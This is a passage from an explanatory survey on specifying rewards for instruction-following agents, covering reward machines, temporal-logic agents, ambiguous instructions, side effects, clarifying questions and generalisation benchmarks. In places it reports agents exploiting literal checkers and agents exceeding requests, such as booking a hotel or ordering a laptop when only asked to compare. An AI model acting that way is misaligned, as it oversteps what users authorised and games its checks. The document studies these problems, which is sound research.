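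A formula also forces the designer to resolve some of the ambiguities in English. Let *held* mean that the agent is holding the grey box, and let *placed* mean that a ball is next to a purple door. One translation of the BabyAI instruction is F(held ∧ F placed). If a ball is already next to the door, the agent satisfies this formula by picking up the box. A designer who thinks that is cheating could write F(held ∧ F(¬placed ∧ X placed)), which requires a ball to arrive at the door after the agent picks up the box.

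### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, put the memory in a small automaton, a device that is always in one of a finite number of states and moves between them according to fixed rules. A *reward machine* has a set of states U, a starting state u₀, and a set of final states at which the episode ends. At each step, it receives the set of propositions that are currently true. One function, δ_u, gives its next state, and another, δ_r, gives the reward. (In the general version, δ_r returns a whole reward function instead of a number.)

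In their example, an agent in an office building has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any of the decorations, which would break them. The machine needs two states besides the end:

| Current state | What happens | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | agent steps on a decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | agent reaches the coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
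| u₁ (has coffee) | agent steps on a decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | agent reaches the office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

If the agent visits the office first, the machine stays in u₀ and the agent earns no reward. If it then gets the coffee, the machine moves to u₁, and returning to the office earns a reward of 1. The two visits to the office earn different rewards because the machine is in a different state each time.

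The agent also needs the machine's state as input. From the corridor, it should go to the coffee if the machine is in u₀ and to the office if the machine is in u₁. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore give the policy both the environment state s and the machine state u, as π(a | s, u). If the pair (s, u) is treated as the state, the reward is Markov again, and the usual training methods apply.

A reward machine can handle sequences, loops, conditions and counting up to a fixed number, as in Oh and colleagues' instruction "Pick up 3 pig". Because it has a finite number of states, it can't count without limit. This rarely matters in practice, since a maximum episode length also limits any count.

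### Agents that follow formulas

An agent can take a formula as its instruction instead of an English sentence. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trained agents on short random sequences in which each step listed things to reach and things to avoid. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and -1 for touching something it had to avoid.

To follow a new formula, their program converts it into a Büchi automaton, which tracks progress much as a reward machine does but marks some states as "accepting" instead of issuing rewards. An agent satisfies the formula if it keeps bringing the automaton back to an accepting state. This works even for tasks that never end, such as going back and forth between two regions. The program then lists the paths through the automaton that would satisfy the formula and chooses the one for which the trained network predicts the highest return.

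They tested this in a seven-by-seven grid containing 12 different letters, each in two places. The agent had trained on sequences of at most three steps. On new formulas that required it to visit 12 letters in order, it succeeded 98% of the time. On formulas with six steps and a letter to avoid before each, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 62% and 13% for two earlier methods. It also succeeded 98% of the time on a complex formula that mentioned 11 letters and needed an automaton with 656 states. But it succeeded only 82% of the time on a much shorter formula, which required it to avoid five particular letters until it reached a sixth, then go to a seventh.

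The results on unseen formulas are impressive, but the agent had practised with every letter in those formulas. In another environment, Jackermeier and Abate increased the number of propositions from 8 coloured regions to 20, and success generally fell. In some training runs, the agent never reliably learned to reach one of the regions, so it failed every task that included that region. For some formulas, the automaton is also too large to build.

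*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the problem of having too many propositions. Its agent works on one step of the formula at a time. Where possible, the program also replaces the agent's separate readings for blue, green and yellow regions with one reading for whatever it should reach and another for whatever it should avoid, so the agent no longer has to learn the colours.

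*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), the most systematic comparison so far, tested six methods in four environments. With the simplified readings, the method from Guo and colleagues succeeded on at least 99% of attempts at tasks with an end point in three environments. But a person had to design the simplification for each environment, and it didn't work in the fourth, a warehouse. The best general method, from *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), succeeded on 90% to 96% of attempts in all four. A method that computes the automaton as needed, from *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026), succeeded on 51% to 83%.

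An agent that works on one step at a time can make an early choice that prevents it from finishing the task. In one of the *Jaxolotl* tests, the agent had to choose between two one-way conveyor belts at the start, and only one of them held the last item on its list. Agents that considered only the next item chose correctly half the time, no better than always taking the same belt. Most agents given the whole task generally did well, even with 32 items. However, every method without the simplified readings got worse as the number of propositions grew, even though the test tasks stayed the same.

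### What stays the same

All six methods need a known set of propositions and an accurate labelling function, which can use information from the simulator that the agent doesn't have. Temporal logic can express "until" and "never", but somebody still has to write the labelling function, including tests such as whether the agent is holding a box. This function does the same job as the individual checkers behind a template.

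Pannacci and colleagues removed part of this requirement. Their agent learned to recognise objects such as the egg and the pickaxe from pictures, using only the formulas and the rewards it received. It did almost as well as an agent given the true labels. But the rewards still depended on the true labels, so the agent learned to reproduce detectors that the environment already had. The set of propositions was also fixed in advance.

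*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) adds parameters to the propositions. The designer writes one test that takes a cube's position as an input, rather than a separate proposition for every place a robot might put the cube. The agent can then handle positions it never trained on. This puts the parameterised checker from the templates inside a formula, but the designer must still write a test by hand for each kind of proposition.

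The number of instructions in BabyAI's grammar is a poor measure of the range of tasks it can express. Adding a seventh colour would almost triple the total, from 2.48 × 10¹⁹ to about 7.19 × 10¹⁹, but the new instructions would only be for the same kinds of task with objects of that colour. The grammar has no word for closing a door, although the scripted bot that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built to demonstrate the tasks can close one. Adding "close" would increase the number of instructions by only about 0.5%, but it would give the agent a new kind of task, and somebody would have to write the test for it.

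Instructions that start out in ordinary English are still limited by the available propositions. Jackermeier and Abate point to work on automatically translating English into formal languages, which could spare people from writing formulas themselves. But if no proposition represents a closed door, a translator has nothing to translate "close the door" into.

Combining rules also carries the designer's choices about meaning into every instruction that uses those rules. Almost every Baby Language instruction contains "next to" at least once. If the designer decides that diagonal cells don't count, a ball touching the corner of a box isn't next to it in any of those instructions.

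## What in ordinary instructions resists a written check?

People often give each other unclear instructions, which the designer of a grammar can leave out. For example, someone might say "move the cup to the bed" in a house with two beds, without mentioning that the cup should arrive in one piece. More programming would fix some of the problems this causes for a checker, but in other cases there is no agreed answer for the checker to return.

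### Ambiguous reference

Fu and colleagues used commands of the form "go to X" and "move X to Y" in 76 simulated house layouts. Some houses contained several copies of an object or location, and one of the illustrated houses has two beds. Suppose the instruction there is "move the cup to the bed", and the checker gives a reward if the cup ends up within a metre of the bed the simulator chose. An agent that takes the cup to the other bed has followed the instruction as worded but gets no reward. If the checker accepts either bed and the speaker is lying ill in one of them, it wrongly rewards an agent that takes the cup to the other.

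Better code can't solve this as long as the reward is r(c, s), because the instruction and the state are the same whichever bed the speaker meant. The reward needs another input, θ, for the speaker's intention. *Assistance games* include this input. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), a person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person can observe its parameters θ. A simulator can supply θ during training because it picks the intended bed. The agent still has only the instruction and the state, so if both beds are equally likely, it can't succeed more than half the time.

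Hill and colleagues had five people carry out instructions that other people had typed. These testers succeeded 75% of the time at finding one of two objects, where random guessing gives 50%, and 69% of the time at putting one of three objects on one of two surfaces, where guessing gives 17%. The best agents did about as well, at 76% and 70%.

Some instructions were unclear, such as "Put a toy on the bed" in a room where any of the objects could be a toy. It was probably clear to its writer, who saw a room with only one movable object. But the testers also confused objects that look alike, such as the car and the bus, and occasionally had trouble with the controls. Hill and colleagues don't say how many failures each problem caused, and the percentages are rough because there were only five testers.

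### Vague words

Even "above" has several reasonable definitions. Bahdanau and colleagues chose to count a red circle as above a blue square only if it is in the cell directly above, which allows 20 arrangements of the two shapes in GridLU. Counting any higher cell in the same column allows 50, and counting any cell in a higher row allows 250.

"Near" has no natural boundary. A checker for "put the chair near the window" might require a distance of less than a metre. That limit would be far too strict for "park near the station", but a programmer can fix this by making the limit depend on the objects. Giving full reward at 99 centimetres and none at 101 is harder to justify. A reward that declines gradually with distance avoids this cutoff, but someone has to choose how fast it declines, and an agent that maximises it will push the chair up against the window.

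A checker for "tidy the room" might require that nothing is left on the floor, which the agent can satisfy by piling everything on the bed. The programmer could add a proper place for every object, but someone who keeps working papers in heaps on the desk may think the result is worse than before.

### Many acceptable outcomes

A short rule can cover every acceptable L-shape in GridLU. Writing a rule for "write a suitable summary of this file" is much harder, and accepting only summaries that match a single stored one would reject most other good ones.

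In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use language models to carry out computer tasks. They took 48 tasks with complete instructions and rewrote each in six ways, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. In one case, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. Each rewritten task kept the original standard for success.

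The average success rate fell from 76.5% to 25.0% when the goals were ambiguous. The checkers probably caused some of this drop, since an agent could write a sensible summary and still fail because it hadn't counted the lines.

### Manner and degree

"Put the mug down gently" and "put the mug down" lead to the same final state, so the checker has to track the movement. It could require the mug to touch the table at less than five centimetres per second. But a speed that is gentle for a mug may crack an egg, and an agent can stay under the limit yet spill the coffee by tilting a full mug.

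The designer also has to decide how much gentleness matters compared with finishing the task, because the word "gently" doesn't specify this. Suppose the reward is 1 for putting the mug down, minus a weight λ times its speed on contact. If λ is too small, the agent will slam the mug down to save time, and if λ is too large, the agent will spend minutes lowering it.

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) separates the task from the user's preference. A programmer supplies the reward for the task, and a language model writes an additional reward for the preference. The model's instructions limit its code to variables the environment already defines. If the simulator doesn't record contact force, the code for "gently" can't use it.

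### Conditions nobody states

A checker for "fetch the cup" might test whether the cup is now next to the person who asked. An agent that knocks over a vase on the way would still get the full reward. The programmer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the agent might also step on the cat or leave the front door open.

This is a version of the *frame problem*, the old difficulty in AI of having to specify what stays the same as well as what changes. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that people easily forget such conditions because the world already satisfies them. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what people want, have looked for ways to infer these conditions instead of listing them.

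**Inverse reward design.** Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that the designer had particular training environments in mind and chose a reward that would produce good behaviour there. If r̃ is the written reward, r\* the true one and M̃ the training environment, then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\tilde r, \tilde M)\right]\right).$$

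Here ξ is the path taken by an agent that follows the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose someone wrote the reward for fetching cups while thinking only of rooms without vases. They might hate a vase to break, not care, or be delighted. All three attitudes lead to the same behaviour in a room without vases, so an agent can't tell from the written reward which one the writer holds. An agent that plans for the worst case will walk around a vase.

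Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an agent interpreting its reward to a person interpreting language. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The agent similarly considers why the designer chose that reward.

In the experiments in "Inverse Reward Design", the designer wrote a reward for a map of dirt, grass and targets, but the test map also contained lava. Agents that planned cautiously with the inferred rewards entered the lava much less often than agents that took the written reward literally. Cautious planning worked even when the agent had no lava detector and had to rely on 50 raw measurements of each cell, although it worked less well when the written reward depended on a classifier trained only on the original terrains.

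The drawback is that the agent also avoids good things that are unfamiliar, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The method also fails if none of the rewards the agent considers is close to the true one, and the rewards they used were all simple weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, allows the possible true rewards to differ in kind from the ones the designer can write. That seems right for instructions, since people can want things they have no words for.

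**Preferences in the state of the world.** Shah and colleagues use a different source of evidence. In their main example, Alice has been walking around a room with a vase in the middle, and the vase is still intact when a robot arrives. She tells the robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase. If she didn't mind breaking it, she would probably have walked straight through it by now. The robot therefore looks for the reward parameters θ that make the current state s₀ most likely, adding up all the ways Alice could have brought it about:

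$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{possible pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta).$$

It then combines the inferred reward with the one for reaching the door.

A simpler method is to penalise every change the robot makes. This protects the vase, but it also prevents changes that people want. In one test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running, and Alice had already used one of the two spare batteries. Robots that penalised change let the train stop unless their instructions explicitly rewarded keeping it running. The robot that reasoned about what Alice had done put in the other battery.

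The method failed when the vase was far from Alice's usual route. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from the intact vase and broke it. Penalising change worked better here. The robot also relied on features that the researchers had coded by hand, including the number of broken vases, so they had to think of vases in advance.

In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) used networks to learn features instead of coding them by hand, and to simulate a person's actions backwards from the current state. In some cases, a simulated robot could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot. But they note that the state of a room can mislead. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, the mess is weak evidence of how clean he would like it to be.

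*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an agent that will learn the true reward later but can't learn more about it until then. Such an agent has a reason to avoid breaking a vase even if it doesn't know whether anyone likes the vase, because it can't undo the damage if the vase turns out to matter.

Current language models are trained on a lot of text about what people value, but they still miss unstated conditions. When Huang and colleagues removed the constraints from their instructions, agents finished about as many tasks as before (77.5%, compared with 77.0%), but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell from 98.7% to 4.7%, and no run both finished the task and obeyed them. The drop shows how much the agents relied on explicit rules, but some of it may not reflect poor judgement, since an agent can't always infer that certain data is off limits.

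Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, designed a fairer test of judgement. In their 205 scenarios, the agent could discover the unstated conditions by looking around, and two independent experts had to agree that people would expect them. For "Delete old documents to free up space", the agent might have to check for backups first. The best of 16 models met every condition in 48.3% of the scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, so models probably do better on everyday requests. In *TREK* (2026), a test of trip planning, the strongest agent did well in most respects but missed unstated needs in 54% of the relevant tasks, for example by booking someone with a pet into a hotel that didn't accept pets.

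### The speaker's purpose

The same instruction can call for different actions depending on why the speaker gives it. A checker for "Turn on Do Not Disturb" could test whether the phone's setting is on, which is enough for someone going to the cinema. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter give the example of someone at a medical appointment, who may need calls from emergency contacts to get through.

An agent can also do more than the user asked. *HINTBench* (2026) includes cases in which a user asks an agent to compare three hotels and it books one, or asks which laptop is most suitable and it orders that laptop. A checker for "find me a hotel" would have to distinguish users who are still choosing from those who are ready to pay.

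The speaker's next actions can help show what an instruction meant. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot assigns a probability to each goal a person might have and updates these probabilities after every action the person takes. The updates require a model of how the person would act under each goal, which somebody has to supply or train.

### Could the agent ask?

An agent that isn't sure which bed the speaker means could ask, as a person would, but its reward would have to make asking worthwhile without encouraging it to ask about everything. If the right bed earns 1, the wrong bed earns 0, and two beds are equally likely, guessing earns 0.5 on average. Asking earns 1 − k, where k is the penalty for bothering the speaker, so the agent should ask if k is less than 0.5. If one bed is 90% likely, it should ask only if k is less than 0.1. Somebody has to choose k, and people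 differ in how many questions they will put up with.

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated household robot on instructions such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in homes with several cups. The reward at each step was

$$r_t = r_1[\text{success}] + r_2[\text{subgoal}] + r_3[\text{useful question}] - r_4[\text{too many questions}] - r_5,$$

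where the brackets again stand for 1 or 0, and r₅ is a small cost for taking time. With a reward only for success, apart from the time cost, the robot never completed the task in new homes. With rewards for subgoals such as picking up the right cup, it succeeded 34.9% of the time. With the full reward, it succeeded 89.8% of the time, although it asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary. Its success rate fell to 65.2% on harder combinations of similar objects.

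Ramrakhya and colleagues used a language model to decide which questions were useful, and gave it information from the simulator, including which cup the user wanted. They also limited the agent to three question templates, such as "Is the object on the X?", because open-ended questions were too hard to judge reliably. So the agent's questions can need templates for the same reason its instructions did.

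*Clarify or Answer* (2026) goes further and uses a hand-written rule to check part of the quality of a question. Its agent, which answers questions about images, gets 0.3 if its clarifying question contains a suitable keyword and matches a pattern such as "which type?", 0.1 if it does only one of these, and −0.1 if it does neither. A pointless question with the right keyword and pattern would also get 0.3. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to score the questions, because an ambiguous request has no single correct question. Its training raised the success rate on simulated booking conversations from about 26% to 46%.

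Asking the user helps only if the agent notices that something is missing. Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if users had answered the agents' questions. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because the agents seldom asked about them. An agent that can see two beds has an obvious reason to ask which one the user means, but nothing prompts it to ask about the vase if it hasn't thought about it.

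### What more programming could fix

One way to separate these difficulties is to imagine showing several people everything that happened, telling them what the speaker had in mind, and asking whether the agent carried out the instruction.

People would agree about most L-shapes and about whether the vase was broken, so a programmer can write tests for these. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter could turn "check for backups" into the precise condition that the agent must call the backup service before it deletes any file. A programmer can code each such condition once somebody has thought of it, but nobody can list them all in advance.

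They would also agree about the two beds, but only because they know which one the speaker meant. A simulator can store that information, and an agent can sometimes get it by asking, but more code can't provide it.

People might disagree about whether a chair is near the window or a room is tidy. The designer can choose a definition, as Bahdanau and colleagues did for "above", but the agent's success rate then measures how well it follows that definition. Reviewers can also disagree about unstated conditions, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only the scenarios on which all their reviewers agreed. Asking the speaker doesn't always settle such disagreements, because someone who wants a tidy room may not have decided whether the papers on the desk count as mess.

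## Do agents follow instructions they were never rewarded for?

An agent needs a reward function only while it trains. A designer who can't write one for every instruction could therefore write reward functions for a few templates, train an agent on those, and rely on it to follow new instructions correctly.

How well this works depends on how the new instruction differs from the ones in training. Suppose an agent has learned to put various toys on a bed or a tray. A new instruction might contain:

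- new wording for a familiar task, such as "stick the cup on the tray" instead of "put the mug on the tray"
- a new combination of familiar words, such as "put the train on the tray" for an agent that has only put the train on the bed
- a longer sequence, such as five of these tasks in a row for an agent that has never done more than two
- a new concept, such as "hang the mug on the hook"

Researchers measure this with held-out instructions, which they keep out of training and use only for testing.

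### New wording for a familiar task

Hill and colleagues trained their agents only on templates such as "Put a mug on the tray", then gave them instructions that people had typed freely for the same tasks. An agent that learned its vocabulary from scratch, with each word as a separate symbol, succeeded 99% of the time on the templates but only 36% on the human instructions. Choosing an object and a surface at random succeeds 17% of the time.

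If "cup" never appears in training, such an agent learns nothing about the word, even if it has learned what "mug" means. Hill and colleagues addressed this by using BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text. BERT converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and words with similar uses tend to get similar numbers. The researchers left BERT unchanged and trained the rest of the agent on its output, so what the agent learned about "mug" could carry over to "cup".

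Using BERT worked well for synonyms. When the researchers replaced both nouns in a template, turning "Put a train on the bed" into "Put a locomotive on the bunk", the best agent with BERT succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 3% for the agent without it.

BERT alone was not enough for the human instructions, partly because people make typing errors, as in "Keep the cup in atub". Three agents with BERT scored between 43% and 54%, while an agent without pretraining that had practised on misspelled templates scored 56%. The best agent used BERT and also trained with simulated typing errors, in which each character had a 1% chance of being replaced by one from a neighbouring key. This agent scored 70% on the human instructions, compared with 69% for people.

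The tasks stayed the same, and the agent had already earned rewards for all 20 of them. The experiment shows that an agent trained on templates can cope with ordinary wording, but it doesn't test whether the agent can do new tasks.

### New combinations of familiar words

Hermann and colleagues trained an agent on single words and about 90% of the possible pairs of a colour and a shape, such as "blue ladder", then tested it on the remaining pairs. Both objects in each test room matched held-out pairs, so the agent couldn't find the right one by ruling out a familiar one. It could follow the new pairs even when it had trained only on pairs and never on "blue" or "ladder" alone.

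An agent with the same design could apply some comparisons to new objects. After learning "larger" and "smaller" with ten shapes, the agent chose correctly between two mugs or two ladders almost every time, although neither shape had appeared in training. It did less well with "lighter" and "darker", but after training on seven colours, its choices for four new colours were still clearly better than chance.

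Chaplot and colleagues trained an agent in the Doom environment on 55 of their 70 instructions and held out the other 15, which contained new combinations of attributes and objects. In the hardest version, where the agent had to look around to find the objects, it reached the right object 83% of the time for the training instructions and 73% for the held-out ones. A second agent, which differed only in how its network combined the words with the picture, reached the right object 24% and 12% of the time.

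The better network used the instruction to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each of 64 visual feature maps, and multiplied each map by its number. Some of these maps came to respond to a particular colour or type of object. For "green pillar", the network could give high numbers to the maps for green things and for pillars, even if those two words had never appeared together. The weaker network placed the numbers representing the words and the picture side by side. But in the easiest version of the environment, both agents scored 100% on the training instructions and about 80% on the held-out ones, so a perfect training score doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow new instructions equally well.

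Oh and colleagues built the expected pattern into training. Their network turns each task *g*, such as [Pick up, Pig], into a list of numbers φ(g). Write Δ(A, B) for the difference φ(A) − φ(B). If visiting a pig is to visiting a sheep as picking up a pig is to picking up a sheep, the two differences should match. The analogy objective pushes the network towards three conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
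\lVert \Delta(A,B) - \Delta(C,D) \rVert &\approx 0 && \text{if A is to B as C is to D} \\
\lVert \Delta(A,B) - \Delta(C,D) \rVert &\ge \tau_{\text{dis}} && \text{if it is not} \\
\lVert \Delta(A,B) \rVert &\ge \tau_{\text{diff}} && \text{if A and B are different tasks}
\end{aligned}
$$

The two thresholds, τ_dis and τ_diff, prevent the network from meeting the first condition by giving every task the same numbers. Once the first condition holds, three familiar tasks determine the fourth:

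$$\varphi(\text{pick up, sheep}) \approx \varphi(\text{pick up, pig}) - \varphi(\text{visit, pig}) + \varphi(\text{visit, sheep}).$$

Without the analogy objective, the agent succeeded on 99.8% of attempts at the training tasks but only 34.8% at new combinations of actions and objects. With it, success on the new combinations rose to 99.5%. For an agent that had practised doing something one, three or five times, the objective also raised success at doing it two, four, six or seven times from 24.9% to 94.5%.

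However, the designers had to supply the analogies. This matters most for "Interact with", which meant picking up some objects and transforming others. The agent could not learn from the training tasks how to treat an object it had never interacted with, and without analogies it succeeded only 2.2% of the time. With analogies it succeeded 99.7% of the time, because Oh and colleagues allowed them only between objects in the same group. This in effect gave the network the right answer for each new object, which is the same information a checker would need.

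### Where new combinations still fail

gSCAN is a broader set of tests for this ability, which researchers call systematic generalisation. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, paired instructions such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously" with a small grid and the correct list of moves. Their network learned from more than 300,000 of these demonstrations instead of from rewards, so sparse reward can't explain its failures. An answer counted as correct only if every move matched.

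A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues trained a transformer on the same data (*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, 2021). Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and in this one, information could flow in both directions between the words and the picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Ruis and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
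| Familiar instructions on new grids | 98 | 100 |
| "Yellow square", after training that never mentioned the colour of yellow squares | 55 | 100 |
| A red square as the target for the first time | 24 | 99 |
| "Small" for a circle that had never been the small one | 35 | 99 |
| Pushing a heavy square after only pulling it | 93 | 100 |
| A target to the south-west, after training on every other direction | 0 | 0 |
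| "Cautiously", after one example | 0 | 0 |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 23 | 22 |

The better network almost eliminated errors in identifying objects, without extra training data, but it didn't fix errors in how to move. In the "cautiously" test, Qiu and colleagues' agent ended up in the right place 98% of the time but never produced the correct moves, which include looking both ways before each step. A checker that tested only the agent's final position would have missed this failure almost entirely. When the target was to the south-west, the agent usually reached the right row or the right column, but never both.

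Some failures come from the training data. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, studied ReaSCAN, a successor to gSCAN with longer descriptions of objects. Their network averaged 82% on ReaSCAN's held-out tests but only 27% on the one that nested one description inside another. For example, the target might be a red square in the same row as a blue cylinder, which is itself in the same column as a green circle. These instructions introduced both conditions with "that is". In training, a second condition always followed "and" and applied to the first object. Nothing in the training data showed that a second "that is" should work differently, and the network treated the two expressions as nearly interchangeable. When the researchers amended the training data to show the difference, the network could handle deeper nesting.

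*Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) finds that a training set with higher entropy, meaning that its examples are less predictable, can partly make up for covering fewer combinations. The experiments use a version of SCAN, gSCAN's text-only predecessor, in which a network translates phrases such as "jump twice" into lists of actions.

The high scores on these tests also demonstrate a narrower ability than they seem to. Sikarwar and colleagues' network scored 99.9% on every ReaSCAN test once they told it where the target was, so nearly all the difficulty lay in finding the target. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) criticizes both benchmarks on similar grounds, because an agent that knows the target can usually read the route directly from the grid. The results are good evidence that a network can work out which object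 a new phrase describes, but much weaker evidence that it can work out a new way to reach a goal.

### Longer sequences

Oh and colleagues trained their agent on lists of four instructions and tested it on lists of 20. It completed 95% of the training lists. On the longer lists, it succeeded 75% of the time when it had practised the individual instructions and 56% of the time when it had not.

Most of the drop from 95% to 75% probably comes from the agent having more chances to make a mistake. If an agent completes four instructions in a row 95% of the time, and does no worse later in the list, it should complete 20 in a row about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The agent had apparently learned to work through a list of almost any length.

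This was possible because one part of the network kept a pointer to the current instruction and another carried out one task at a time. A network without this division completed only 1% of the training lists and none of the longer ones. Similarly, the agents that Jackermeier and Abate trained on sequences of three steps could follow sequences of 12 because a program tracked their progress through the formula.

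Ruis and colleagues trained a network on routes of up to 15 actions, using every instruction that would appear in the test, and then placed the targets further away. The network got 19% of 16-action routes right, but fewer than 2% of 17-action routes and fewer than 1% of longer ones.

### New concepts

An agent needs some source of information to learn what an unfamiliar word means. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, that source was rewards, but the agent needed fewer of them as its vocabulary grew. An agent that already knew the names of 20 objects learned another 20 faster than an agent that knew only two, and both learned faster than one starting from scratch. Part of the advantage came from already knowing how to move around and tell objects apart.

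New names for objects are probably the easiest case, since the agent does the same thing with each object. The word "cautiously" changes how the agent moves. Ruis and colleagues increased the number of examples of it from one to 50, and their network still got only 4.6% of the test instructions right.

Pretraining on text can supply some of the missing meaning. BERT could connect "locomotive" to "train", and a larger language model could provide a definition of "cautiously". But the similarity between "hang" and "suspend" doesn't help an agent that has never learned to hang anything up. The agent would still have to discover the right movements, and in reinforcement learning that requires a reward.

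### How much practice does it take?

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues measured how many episodes an agent needed to reach 99% success on some of the easier BabyAI tasks. Going to a red ball in a room that otherwise held only grey boxes took about 16,000 episodes. When the other objects varied in colour and shape, it took around 300,000. The target was always the red ball in these two tasks, so the agent could ignore the instruction. Going to whichever object the instruction named took about a million episodes, and putting one named object next to another took between 2.2 and 2.7 million.

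All of this took place in a single small room. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per judgement. At that speed, one person would need one to two years of full-time work to judge the episodes for "put next to" alone. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that training with a real person would require at least a thousandfold improvement, enough to reduce those years to an afternoon.

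Agents were also trained by imitation, using a million demonstrations from a scripted bot for each level. On the hardest level, which uses the whole language, the agent succeeded 77% of the time. A million demonstrations can cover only a tiny fraction of the language's instructions, so the agent must have learned to combine words to do this well, though it needed far more practice than a person would.

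Better networks somewhat reduced the amount of training needed. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) made three small changes to the agent's network and how it received visual information. Success on the hardest level rose to 90.4%, although this figure comes from a single training run. The "put next to" task now took about 0.9 to 1 million episodes, hundreds of times more than a person could comfortably judge.

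Practice on one task can help an agent learn a related one, but the designer can't assume it will. An agent that had first learned "go to" needed 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations to learn "pick up" with descriptions such as "on your left", while an agent without that practice needed 204,000 to 241,000. But an agent that had practiced finding the only object in a maze was slower to learn to find a named object there.

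### Using a language model as a planner

Pretrained language models recombine words much better than these small networks do. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a pretrained model solved SCAN from a prompt with only 14 examples, less than 0.1% of the training data that earlier methods used. Training a network specifically to recombine words is less reliable. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) reports systematic limits in networks that practise on many small artificial languages.

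SCAN requires only a written list of actions, but an agent also has to carry them out. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* describes SuperIgor, a system in which a language model with 14 billion parameters turns each instruction into several possible plans. A policy trained from scratch by reinforcement learning receives one step of a plan at a time. The language model then learns to prefer the plans that the policy carried out most successfully.

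The researchers tested SuperIgor in CrafText, a game-like world where the agent gathers materials and makes tools. Their collection has more than 900 instructions, such as "craft a furnace and then collect wood". The agent fails if it completes any goal that the instruction didn't mention, even by accident, so it can't score well by doing a bit of everything.

After 5 billion steps of training, SuperIgor succeeded on 21% of attempts at the combined instructions it had trained on, compared with 8% for agents without plans. When those instructions were reworded, it still succeeded on 20%. On new combinations of goals that had all appeared in training, success fell to between 12% and 17%, depending on the version. An agent trained on plans written by people succeeded on 43% of attempts at the instructions it had trained on, but only 22% on new combinations.

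Tripling the policy's training to 15 billion steps, while keeping the language model and its plans fixed, left success in training at about 30%. Adjusting the plans to suit the policy improved its performance on new combinations from 11% to 17%.

Agents in 2026 may be able to do better than these results, because the language model was small and the policy started with no knowledge of the world. The agent handled new wording almost as well as old, but it often failed to carry out even the instructions it had practised, which suggests that understanding a new sentence is no longer the main obstacle. The experiments didn't test new concepts. SuperIgor also still needs a program to check whether the agent completed the whole instruction, although it needs no reward for each step of a plan.

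### Which rewards can a designer leave out?

An agent that generalises to new wording and new combinations needs fewer rewarded episodes, which would matter a great deal if people were judging the results. But it saves the designer little code, because one checker can already reward every way of asking for the mug on the tray, and one parameterised checker can reward every pair of a small object and a surface. The designer has to write the same checker for "on" whether or not the agent generalises.

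Designers would save the most work if agents could generalise to new kinds of outcome, because each kind needs its own test. An agent may be able to reach some of these outcomes without a new reward, using skills it already has. For example, if it can pick things up and put them down, a language model could break "clear the tray" into familiar steps. People could then judge a few hundred attempts to see whether this works, as Bahdanau and colleagues did for their L-shapes.

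An agent that has never hung anything up needs to practise hanging the mug on a hook, even if a language model can describe what to do. That practice requires a way to detect when the mug is hanging from the hook.

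## Can a reward model be learned from examples of completed instructions?

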